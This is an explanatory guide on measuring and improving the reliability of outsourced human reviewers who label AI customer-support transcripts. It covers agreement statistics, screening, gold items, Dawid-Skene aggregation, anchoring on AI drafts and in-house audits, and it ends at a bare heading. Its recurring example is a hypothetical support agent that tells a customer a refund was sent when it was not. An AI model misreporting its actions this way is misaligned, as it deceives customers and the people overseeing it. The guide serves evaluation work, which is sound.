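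Agreement on failures is probably the most useful of these percentages for a buyer. It is twice the number of transcripts that both reviewers failed, divided by the total number of fail labels. In the example, that is 40 ÷ 80, or 50%. The same calculation for passes gives 680 ÷ 720, or 94%. If both reviewers fail the same share of transcripts, kappa is the sum of these two agreement rates minus 1.

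A buyer should ask the supplier for the four counts in the first table, since anyone can calculate the other measures from them. The counts should come from randomly chosen transcripts and from labels that reviewers gave before discussing them. For labels with several error types, the buyer needs a figure for each type, because a good average can hide a category that reviewers apply inconsistently. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* similarly recommends checking each category's kappa.

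An agreement figure may compare a person with a language model. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), one of the two reviewers who labelled the whole dataset was a model. The paper reports the result as agreement between a human and a model, and adds a separate check with a second person. A supplier's sales page may not disclose that a reviewer was a model, so it is worth asking whether all the reviewers were people.

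### Customary thresholds

Once a buyer has a kappa, the natural question is whether it is good enough. Most people answer it with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Name |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

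Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them for discussing a single example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same category for 43% of one group of patients and 48% of another. The paper does not relate the divisions to the harm that wrong labels do. A later paper, *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, describes them as a guideline that Landis and Koch recommended to practitioners, which goes further than the original passage.

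Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. In his textbook *Content Analysis*, he advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. He traced these numbers to the policy of a 1969 study of television violence that he had worked on. They too are conventions, and he advised researchers to choose a threshold based on how serious a wrong conclusion would be.

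By these standards, the reviewers in the example have a "moderate" kappa of 0.44 and an alpha too low for even a tentative conclusion. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis and Koch names to AC1, because values of kappa and AC1 aren't comparable. Doing so here would rate agreement on the same labels "almost perfect".

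A result can also cross a threshold by chance. With 400 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval around the example's kappa runs from about 0.30 to 0.59. With 100, it would run from about 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial". A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier that reports only one number from a small double-labelled batch.

### Agreement on AI conversations

The agreement people reach on similar work matters more than thresholds from medicine and television research. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) is the closest match to outside reviewing. The study collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, and hired workers through Surge, a labelling company. A Surge employee picked 125 workers with good records on earlier projects, and a second worker labelled 100 of the conversations again.

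In some tasks, the workers rated a quality such as relevance from 1 to 5, either for the whole conversation or for each reply. In others, they marked each reply yes or no for a particular behaviour, such as ignoring what the user had just said. Agreement, measured by alpha, was higher for most of the yes-or-no labels than for most of the ratings.

In later papers on the same conversations, agreement is higher for yes-or-no labels than for ratings. The yes-or-no labels that Finch, Paek and Choi analysed have implied kappas between about 0.41 and 0.65. For ratings of whole conversations, *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports alphas between 0.13 and 0.41 among Surge workers, with 0.29 for overall quality. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the labels apply to single replies and the ratings to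 whole conversations. Training may also account for some of the difference, since workers had to pass a test on practice conversations before they could do the yes-or-no tasks, and the 2022 paper describes no such test for the ratings.

Better agreement took more time. The final set of yes-or-no labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation. But time alone doesn't explain the better agreement, because rating every reply from 1 to 5 took 19.9 minutes and produced less agreement than most of the yes-or-no labels. Asking a specific question seems to improve agreement more than having reviewers look more closely. For example, reviewers will probably answer "Did the agent report an action that it did not complete?" more consistently than "How helpful was the agent, from 1 to 5?"

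Ratings can be useful even when agreement on single conversations is low. If the errors go in both directions, they partly cancel in an average, so a company could still use the ratings to compare this month's agent with last month's, but not to judge whether a particular customer got bad service.

The chatbots in these studies date from 2022 or earlier and only chatted. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the ride-hailing company Didi, is closer to the support example because its agents use tools. Annotators saw two successful attempts at the same booking and chose the more efficient one, with ties allowed. On 23 pairs in which the attempts differed only in their tool calls, two annotators gave the same answer 78.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663. On 17 other pairs, which differed in how many messages the agent sent the user, they agreed every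 time.

Raw agreement on the 23 pairs is lower than the 90% in the worked example, but kappa is higher because the annotators spread their answers more evenly over the options. The sample is so small that one changed answer would move raw agreement by four points, and the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. The annotators were also interns or employees whose jobs included labelling, so the result is weak evidence of what an outside supplier would deliver.

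Other work from 2026 suggests that people agree fairly well on whether an agent succeeded:

- In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents had completed tasks on a computer, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 depending on the agent. The highest raw agreement, 98.6%, came with a slightly lower kappa (0.86) than 97.7% did (0.88), which is the base-rate effect again.
- In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students agreed on 88.4% of judgements about phone agents. Successes and failures were almost equally common, so that works out at a kappa of roughly 0.77.

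Agreement falls when annotators also have to say what kind of error they saw. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two people labelled 185 agent runs and reached a kappa of 0.751 on whether a run contained any of the listed failures. Kappa for individual failure types ranged from 0.792 for getting stuck in a loop to 0.472 for "other", and the two people chose exactly the same set of labels for only 63.2% of runs. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators matched an average of 84.7% of the final labels for the source of the risk on 50 unsafe runs, but only 67.3% of those for how the agent failed.

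Agreement also depends on the material being labelled. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the step at which a run went irretrievably wrong. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.674 on longer coding tasks. The 0.674 overstates agreement because it excludes the 24 coding runs, out of 110, on which no two annotators chose the same step. A supplier that removes "ambiguous" transcripts before calculating agreement will inflate its figure in a similar way.

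### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Good agreement shows that reviewers apply a rubric consistently, but they can all make the same mistake. If two reviewers both skip the tool results, they will both wrongly pass the kettle conversation. A third reviewer with the same habit would make the vote unanimous without correcting the error.

Disagreement sets a lower limit on the number of errors. If every transcript has one correct label, each of the 40 disputed transcripts in the example has one wrong label, so at least 5% of the 800 labels are wrong. The table doesn't give an upper limit, because the 340 transcripts that both reviewers passed could include any number of failures that both missed.

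Reviewers are more likely to make the same errors when they start from the same draft. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people labelled each of 1,184 failed coding runs, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. Both reviewed the same draft labels and supporting evidence, written by Claude Opus 4.6. They may well have corrected the draft carefully, but any mistake they both accepted would count as agreement, so the kappas can't show how well they would have agreed on their own.

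*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert reviewed 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, a public set of agent runs with human labels, and judged that 8 of the runs labelled as successes were failures. In one of them, the task was to find an item pictured in a desktop screenshot, but the agent had picked a screenshot from a phone. The expert could be wrong about some of the eight, but the phone screenshot looks like an oversight by the original reviewer. To catch such errors, a buyer needs gold items or a comparison with its own staff's labels, as well as a measure of agreement between outside reviewers.

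### Human agreement as a benchmark for automated judges

A company can also use agreement between people as a benchmark for an automated judge. If two reviewers match each other only 84% of the time, a judge that matches a reviewer 85% of the time is doing about as well as a second reviewer, even though 85% may look poor on its own.

In *LocalLSTC*, the language model GPT-5.6-sol labelled the same 185 runs as the two people, and the paper compares it with each of them separately. Its kappas were 0.632 and 0.637, against 0.751 between the people. This is a sensible comparison because all three figures measure agreement between two raters on the same question and the same runs. Finch and colleagues took a similar approach with their chatbot replies, keeping both sets of human labels without adjudicating between them and averaging the model's score against each.

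Comparing agreement scores can be misleading when reviewers were answering different questions. *RideWay* reports a kappa of 0.813 between a person and a panel of AI judges, well above the 0.658 between two human annotators. But the person and the panel were judging whether a booking had succeeded, while the annotators were judging which of two successful attempts was more efficient. The paper's 23 difficult pairs allow a fairer comparison. An automated efficiency score agreed with the two annotators on 52.2% and 60.9% of these pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 78.3%, so their judgements had something in common that the score did not capture.

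A good automated judge can agree with human reviewers more often than they agree with each other, although many researchers call human agreement a ceiling for such judges. Suppose two reviewers are each right on 95% of pass-or-fail labels and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree with each other on 90.5% of transcripts, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 95%. But when both reviewers miss the same error, such as the payment error in the kettle conversation, a judge that flags it will lose marks for disagreeing with them.

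### Is disagreement always error?

The discussion so far has treated a disputed label as a sign that somebody was wrong, which the company should address by improving the rubric, retraining the reviewers and adjudicating what remains. There is good evidence that this can work. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, first-round kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because annotators read the boundaries between failure types differently. Finch, Finch and Choi also improved agreement in the pilots for their 2022 study by giving annotators fewer labels to handle at once. Among the graduate annotators, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50, though the pilots were small and used different conversations. The disagreement that went away was probably due to overload or confusion and not worth preserving.

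In their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty drew on their work on crowd labelling of medical text to argue that disagreement often comes from ambiguous text or overlapping categories, as well as from careless workers. Forcing everyone to agree therefore discards information about which items are unclear. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank added that careful people can have good reasons for choosing different labels, and proposed keeping the individual labels when training and testing models.

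In *RideWay*, for example, annotators disagreed about efficiency. An extra tool call might waste time, or it might confirm something the customer cares about. Han and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence that counting calls alone can't distinguish the two. A single adjudicated label for each pair would have hidden the disagreement.

The obvious objection to Aroyo, Welty and Plank is that careless work also causes disagreement, and split votes alone don't show the cause. Plank accepts that some labels are mistakes. A buyer can partly identify the cause by checking where the disagreements fall. If most of them involve one reviewer, that person may need retraining. If they cluster on certain transcripts whoever labels them, the rubric is probably unclear or the question has no single answer. Asking reviewers for a short reason and giving them an "unclear" option both help to show whether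 the rubric or the question is the problem.

A company also has to act on its labels, which is a practical reason to settle disagreements. For the kettle refund, the company decides what counts as a failure and the payment log shows what happened, so a three-to-two split among five reviewers isn't a useful difference of opinion. But if two of the five think the agent's apology sounded cold, some customers probably will too, and the company would learn more from that 40% than from a majority verdict that the tone was fine.

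## How do labelling services keep reviewers accurate?

When a question has a right answer, such as whether a customer's refund went through, a supplier can help keep its reviewers accurate by testing applicants, training the ones it accepts, and hiding transcripts with known answers in their work. It can also collect several labels for each transcript, send disputes to someone senior, and retrain or remove reviewers who do badly. Most of these controls work well against one reviewer's mistakes but poorly against a mistake that all the reviewers make.

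### Screening tests

In a screening test, applicants label a few items before the supplier gives them paid work. The most useful tests for a buyer compare applicants' labels with those of the buyer's own staff. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier language model, describes four tests for the people who wrote and ranked answers for the model. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the third, applicants graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of them. The third test would therefore reject good writers who had passed the first but whose standards differed from the team's.

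Many applicants fail such tests. *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of whether models understand social norms, paid 350 people from the crowd platform Prolific $1 each to take a screening task, and a third of them passed. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), a study of crowd workers who judged summaries, kept 12 of 200 applicants.

A short test lets in many mediocre reviewers by luck. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), applicants labelled ten items and needed more than 85% agreement with in-house annotators, which meant matching them on at least nine. Someone who is right 80% of the time would pass 38% of the time. If all 1,000 applicants had flipped a coin between the two answers on each item, about 11 would have passed. Only 29 people were selected, so the researchers were sensible to also ask for written reasons and read them. The same 80% reviewer would have passed *Llama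 2*'s longer test 23% of the time.

Screening can't show how reviewers will work weeks later, or how they will handle kinds of transcript that weren't in the test. Test items also tend to be clear-cut, because the tester needs an undisputed answer. To address this, *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, included two deliberately ambiguous questions among ten and required applicants to recognise at least one as ambiguous. A support company could similarly include a transcript that its rubric doesn't settle.

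Crowd platforms also offer ready-made filters for workers, which vary in quality. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that filters for location and basic skill improved agreement, but that workers commonly use a VPN to hide where they are and get past the location filter. A filter on past work may be more reliable. In *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* (2023), Łajewska and Balog paid crowd workers to highlight the parts of a passage that answered a question. Regular Mechanical Turk workers scored 0.36 for agreement with experts' highlights, where 1 is a perfect match. "Masters", who have a badge from the platform for good past work, scored 0.54 and cost two cents more per passage.

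### Training rounds

Even careful, capable reviewers may not know the buyer's rules. *Cicero* (2018), a system in which crowd workers argued over their answers, first filtered workers by their score on gold items, but this didn't work well because it didn't teach them the complicated rules. *Cicero* then replaced the filter with a quiz that explained each rule, gave feedback on every answer and dismissed workers who ran out of retries before reaching the pass mark.

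Łajewska and Balog trained their workers throughout the job. They kept the best 15 of the 20 people who completed a qualification task, whether or not those 15 had the masters badge. In response to these workers' questions, they expanded the guidelines and included a list of tricky cases. They then sent out the work in daily batches over about two weeks. After each batch, an expert checked randomly chosen items on which workers had disagreed, discussed mistakes with the people who had made them and sent general advice to everyone. The workers also discussed difficult passages with one another on Slack.

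On the questions from the earlier trial, all three trained workers highlighted 38% of the text that any of them highlighted, compared with 25% for three experts. But the trained workers' match with the experts' highlights was still 0.54, the same as for the masters before training. Łajewska and Balog regard these results as a success, and perhaps nobody could have matched experts who differed so much among themselves. The workers may also have taught each other a shared style that wasn't particularly close to the experts'. A buyer should therefore judge a training round by whether reviewers move closer to the in-house labels, not just to each other.

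### Hidden gold items

Once paid work starts, the supplier can mix gold items into it without telling reviewers which ones they are. This can reveal someone who has become careless or has misunderstood a rule. The difficulty is that a few gold items give a very rough estimate of accuracy:

Standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of gold items)

If a reviewer who is right 80% of the time labels 20 gold items, the standard error of their score is about 9 percentage points, so they will usually get between 13 and 19 right. If the pass mark is 18, they have a 21% chance of passing, while a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a 32% chance of failing.

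More gold items would reduce the standard error, but they take as long to read as any other transcript. If six reviewers each do 200 of the 1,200 readings in the support example, adding 20 gold items per reviewer raises the $6,000 bill by $600. Adding 100 per reviewer would raise it by $3,000 and reduce the standard error to 4 points.

The share of failures among the gold items matters as well. If a tenth are failures, as in ordinary traffic, a reviewer who passes everything scores 90%. Making half of them failures would cut that score to 50% and make the reviewer easy to spot. Even then, a set of 20 would contain only ten failures, so the standard error on the share of failures a reviewer catches would be about 13 percentage points.

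Some checks test only whether a reviewer has read the text. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked crowd workers to count the messages in a conversation and name the last film mentioned. The researchers sent back 10% of the work to be redone. A worker could pass both checks and still misunderstand what counted as a good reply.

If the supplier labels the gold items, the labels can also repeat any misreading it has of the buyer's policy, so it is safer for the buyer's staff to decide them.

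### Several reviewers per transcript

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right on about 90% of transcripts (all three are right on 51.2%, and exactly two are right on 38.4%). With five such reviewers, the majority is right on 94%. These figures hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake on a transcript doesn't make another's more likely.

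Now suppose that all the reviewers misread one line of the rubric. They read "your money is on its way" as a promise rather than a report of a completed action, so they all mislabel the same 10% of transcripts. Each labels 89% of the rest correctly, which keeps their individual accuracy at 80%. The table compares the two cases. The last column assumes that errors are independent, that 10% of conversations are failures, and that reviewers catch 80% of failures and pass 80% of good conversations.

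| Reviewers | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with a shared misreading | Failure rate they would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 26% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 18% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 15% |

If reviewers all share the same misreading, adding more of them cannot raise accuracy above 90%. The company would pay for five opinions on each conversation and still get a failure rate that left out every false report of a refund.

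The last column shows that a reviewer can overstate the failure rate even when errors are independent. Good conversations outnumber failures nine to one, so there are more false alarms than missed failures, and a single reviewer would report a failure rate more than twice the true one. *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty* (Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania, 2007) found a similar pattern in hospital case reviews, where one reviewer tended to overestimate the likelihood of medical errors and several reviewers were more accurate.

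### Weighting reviewers by their accuracy

A majority vote counts the best and worst reviewers equally. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Its data came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients from a standard form (R Documentation, *anesthesia*). One of the anaesthetists rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

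For a pass-or-fail label, the method works like this:

1. Guess the label of each transcript, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate the base rate of failures, the share of failures each reviewer catches and the share of good conversations each wrongly fails.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each transcript is a failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. From now on, a transcript with a 60% probability of failure counts as 0.6 of a failure and 0.4 of a pass.

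Step 3 uses two scores:

Fail score = base rate × the chance of each reviewer's label if the transcript is a failure

Pass score = (1 − base rate) × the chance of each reviewer's label if it is a pass

Probability of failure = fail score ÷ (fail score + pass score)

Each score multiplies together the chances for all the reviewers. The next table applies one round to 100 transcripts with three reviewers.

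| A | B | C | Transcripts | Majority vote | Probability of failure after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Fail | 2 | Fail | Over 99% |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | 8 | Fail | 98% |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | 8 | Fail | 98% |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 | Fail | 79% |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 2 | Pass | 61% |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 4 | Pass | 11% |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 4 | Pass | 11% |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 70 | Pass | Under 1% |

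The majority fails 20 transcripts, so the first estimate of the base rate is 20%. Reviewer A failed 18 of those 20, while B and C failed 12 each. Of the 80 transcripts that the majority passed, A failed two (2.5%), and B and C failed four each (5%). For a transcript that only A failed, the scores are:

Fail score = 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0288

Pass score = 0.80 × 0.025 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0181

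After one round, the probability of failure is 0.0288 ÷ 0.0469, or 61%, which overturns the majority on these two transcripts. A's verdict outweighs those of B and C because A rarely fails a conversation without support from another reviewer, and B and C miss many failures. A second round raises the probability to 79%.

If the rounds continue, the estimate of A's false alarms falls towards zero and the estimated probability that the two transcripts are failures rises towards 1. Two transcripts are far too little evidence for that much confidence. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) warn in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the standard method often gives implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption about accuracy, equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct.

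The method can be considerably more accurate than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who made different kinds of error on different classes. With three labels per item, the method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. The gain was about three percentage points when the errors followed a simpler pattern and no annotators were deliberately bad. Real reviewers are less likely than simulated ones to make their mistakes independently.

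A buyer can try this method without the supplier's help, because Toloka, a labelling platform, publishes a ready-made version. The buyer needs every individual label, with a code for the person who gave it, and not just the final verdicts.

### When the method fails

Dawid and Skene's method doesn't work with only two reviewers. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes this point about medical observers and argues for using three. For a pass-or-fail label, two reviewers can produce four combinations, whose shares give three independent numbers, but the method has to estimate five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates per reviewer). With three reviewers, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

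Even then, the labels alone can't determine which conversations are a "pass" and which are a "fail". Swapping the two in every estimated answer, and adjusting the reviewers' estimated error rates to match, fits the data equally well, so the analyst has to assume that reviewers are usually right. Dawid and Skene called their procedure "slow but sure", but *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that a run may not reach the best-fitting solution. Running it from several starting guesses helps guard against this and takes little extra computation.

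Shared errors do more damage. Suppose 20 of the 100 transcripts are failures and A catches all of them. B and C skip the tool results, so both miss the same ten failures, and the majority vote finds only the other ten. Step 2 then gives B and C perfect records and A a false-alarm rate of 11% (ten of the 90 supposed passes). Step 3 gives the ten missed transcripts a zero probability of failure, because two apparently perfect reviewers passed them. More rounds don't change these estimates, so A is still rated the worst reviewer despite being the only accurate one.

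*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in language models, where the method can treat agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true. This can also happen with people who read the same text. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that its independence assumption requires that coders' errors not depend on the text's content. Support transcripts will often violate this assumption, because a nicely worded reply to a failed refund can mislead every reviewer.

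Gold items, whose answers are fixed in advance, can help here. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test for models that process video and sound, used them to set each annotator's starting error rates. Gold items would reveal B and C's misses only if some of those items were failed refunds.

The method also assumes that each transcript has one true label. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied it to two sets of conversations that more than a hundred people had rated as safe or unsafe. It assigned more than 99% probability to a single answer for 92% of items in one set and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised safe items only 50–61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli interprets this as the method treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence. Kohli judged the method against the raw split of votes, and concedes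 that someone who believes in a single true answer would see the results differently. The method therefore suits a question like the refund better than one about the tone of an apology.

### Senior review

In the 80% example, two reviewers with independent errors will agree on the right label for 64% of transcripts, agree on the wrong one for 4% and disagree on 32%. If a senior reviewer settles the disputes and is right on 95% of them, the final labels are about 94% accurate, the same as with a majority vote of five reviewers.

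This is also cheaper than five outside readings, which would cost $10,000 for 400 transcripts at the prices in the example. Two outside readings cost $4,000, and having the buyer's own staff settle 128 disputes costs $2,560, for a total of $6,560. Even if the disputed transcripts took twice as long to settle, the total would be $9,120.

But the senior reviewer never sees the 4% on which both reviewers are wrong, or anything that all the reviewers misread in the same way. To find those errors, someone senior also has to read a random sample of undisputed transcripts. Google recommends a similar check in *Build an expert judge*, a Chrome for Developers guide to making an automated judge. A second expert checks a small part of the first one's work, and if they disagree, they fix the rubric before labelling any more.

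Another opinion helps most when it is based on different evidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that when opinions share a lasting bias, a method that treats each new one as independent can assign near certainty to a wrong label. In their experiment, language models checked factual claims after reading background notes, some of which contained errors. One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The book was published that day, so the original label, "refuted", was correct, but the notes gave the date as 22 September. A first model relied on the notes and judged the label wrong, and a second replaced it with an incorrect one. A third model, which hadn't seen the notes, looked up the date and restored the correct label.

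Their system is designed to recognise when agreement might reflect a shared bias. It made no errors on 40 claims, while a version that assumed the labels were independent made one, too small a difference to prove much. A simple rule, which gets a second label and sends any disagreement to the independent checker, also made no errors but cost 44% more. That rule may be good enough for a buyer. In the kettle case, the independent checker would be someone who opens the payment log instead of rereading the chat.

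### Retraining or removing a reviewer

A single low score on gold items is weak grounds for dismissing a reviewer. Suppose the supplier removes everyone who gets fewer than 15 out of 20. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has a 20% chance of falling below that line. In a team of six such reviewers, there is a 73% chance that at least one will, so the supplier would usually lose somebody who was no worse than the rest. The supplier can judge reviewers better by adding up their scores over several months and checking whether the rest of the team missed the same items.

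Removing people because they disagree with the majority is riskier. In the example where B and C skip the tool results, A looks like the problem. If the supplier replaces A with someone who works like B and C, agreement will improve and half the failures will go unnoticed.

Removing a poor reviewer also doesn't fix the labels they have already given. If one of the six reviewers is removed, 200 readings may need replacing, which costs $1,000 at the prices in the example. This is one reason to put more effort into screening. In *Needle in a Haystack*, screening workers beforehand with a two-stage test worked better than using a statistical filter to discard bad labels afterwards.

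### How much of the conversation reviewers see

How a buyer presents the task can change the labels even when the reviewers stay the same. Siro and colleagues tested this with replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowd workers judged whether a reply was relevant to the request and how useful it was. Some saw only the current exchange, some also saw the previous three messages, and others the previous seven. When judging usefulness, they also saw the user's next message.

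Workers who saw less of the conversation gave more positive ratings, apparently because they had nothing to compare the reply with. Relevance ratings from workers who saw no earlier messages matched those from workers who saw seven only 61% of the time, and usefulness ratings matched only 15% of the time.

The table gives the kappas for each condition. With only 40 replies, small differences between them could easily be chance.

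| What workers saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's goal, as worded by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

More context improved agreement on relevance, but agreement on usefulness fell when workers saw all seven messages. Siro and colleagues explain that the messages sometimes conflicted, as when the system recommended a film the user had already seen and the user then promised to watch it.

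They recommend showing reviewers the first request as a cheap substitute for the whole conversation. This probably suits film recommendations, since those users mostly wanted the same thing throughout. It would be a poor choice for customer support, where a customer may begin by asking about a delivery and end up wanting a refund. In the kettle case, reviewers who saw only the first request and the agent's answer would probably agree closely with each other, but they would all miss the failure.

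Splitting a text into pieces can also make labels worse and more expensive. When Łajewska and Balog gave workers single sentences instead of whole passages, the master workers' agreement with the experts fell from 0.54 to 0.41, and the cost per passage rose from 38 cents to 56 cents.

### Showing reviewers an AI's label first

Google's Chrome for Developers guide suggests having a language model write the first labels, with reasons, for experts to check and correct, because "it's faster to verify than create a judgment from scratch". The approach is also attractive because an AI's labels are much cheaper than an expert's.

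*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers tagged excerpts from community discussions with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. The other groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

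Without suggestions, the workers' majority tags overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's. With suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. Telling workers that the tags came from AI did not prevent this increase. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19.

The suggestions saved no time either. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Workers also reported more confidence in their answers when they saw suggestions.

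AI suggestions can sway reviewers' labels, which matters most when a company uses those labels to test the same AI. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's tags with the workers' majority tags using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed tags and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. In a repeat of the experiment, Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 and 0.79. Each model's tags were the same in both comparisons, so the higher scores came from changes in the human labels.

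The usual controls would not have caught the shift. Each worker answered two hidden check questions, which the researchers chose because nearly everyone agreed on the answers. Workers failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between those who saw AI suggestions and those who didn't. People could answer easy questions correctly while following the AI on harder ones. Agreement between reviewers would also have been misleading, as it can be whenever they start from the same draft.

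Google's advice concerns experts, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers do. Their task was also deliberately subjective, and it used older models whose tags often differed from people's. An expert who checks a clear claim against a payment log may well work faster with a draft and be just as accurate. But Google recommends drafts for the labels used to decide whether an automated judge is good enough, where copied mistakes do the most harm. If the judge is wrong on 40 of the 400 support transcripts and reviewers who see its verdicts accept half of those errors, it will appear to be 95% accurate instead of 90%.

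The same guide offers a safer way to use a model: have an expert and an AI judge label the same items separately, then compare their labels. A company that also wants reviewers to consider the AI's reasons could have them record their own label first, then show them the AI's label and reasons and let them revise their answer. If it keeps both the original and revised labels, it can use the original ones to measure the AI judge and the revised ones to find errors the reviewers had missed.

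## How closely do outside labels match in-house judgement?

Even when a supplier tests, trains and supervises its reviewers well, their labels may still differ from those the company would have given. To check for this, the company has its own staff label some of the same transcripts and compares the results. In the support example, staff label 100 of the 400 transcripts, at a cost of $2,000.

### Running the audit

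The company draws the 100 transcripts at random after the supplier has delivered all its labels. If the supplier knew in advance which ones staff would check, it could take extra care over them. Staff use the same transcripts and rubric as the outside reviewers, but they don't see the labels from the reviewers or the automated judge.

Staff who label without seeing another reviewer's verdict can't be swayed by it, but *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that this also leaves people without support when they have to give an overall judgement of a long answer against a complex rubric. Short yes-or-no questions should help with this too.

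Staff need some practice too. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) had five people check test questions for systems that turn plain requests into database queries. Three were PhD students who knew the research, and two were paid outsiders with professional database experience. All five first spent an hour on ten practice items, which didn't count towards the results, to agree on what the checklist meant. They then labelled the same 250 items independently, without seeing any automated verdicts.

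Suppose the audit of the support transcripts comes out like this:

| | Staff fail | Staff pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers fail | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Outside reviewers pass | 4 | 82 | 86 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The outside reviewers matched in-house judgement on 88 of the 100 transcripts, two fewer than if they had passed every transcript unread. They missed four of the ten failures and raised eight false alarms.

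*Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a guide to automated evaluators, recommends giving priority to catching failures while keeping false alarms at a tolerable level. That suits a company looking for customers who never got their refund. But both errors matter when a company is estimating its failure rate, because missed failures lower the estimate and false alarms raise it. These errors partly cancel out, so the reviewers' rate of 14% is only four points above the staff's 10%, although they disagree on 12 transcripts.

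A sample of 100 also leaves a good deal of room for chance. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

Agreement ± 1.96 × √(agreement × (1 − agreement) ÷ number of labels compared)

For 88 matches in 100, this gives a range of about 82% to 94%. The formula is rough when the sample is small or agreement is high. The more reliable Wilson interval gives 80% to 93%. If the contract required 90% agreement, this audit couldn't show whether the supplier had met it. Narrowing the range to three points either side would require auditing about 450 transcripts, more than the whole batch.

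Treating several labels from one transcript as independent makes the margin of error look smaller than it is. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared an automated judge with trained annotators on 3,864 rubric items and found 95.37% agreement. The same formula gives a margin of 0.66 percentage points. But the items came from only 216 sessions, and someone who misunderstands a session may get several of its items wrong, so the real margin is probably wider.

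### Looking for missed failures

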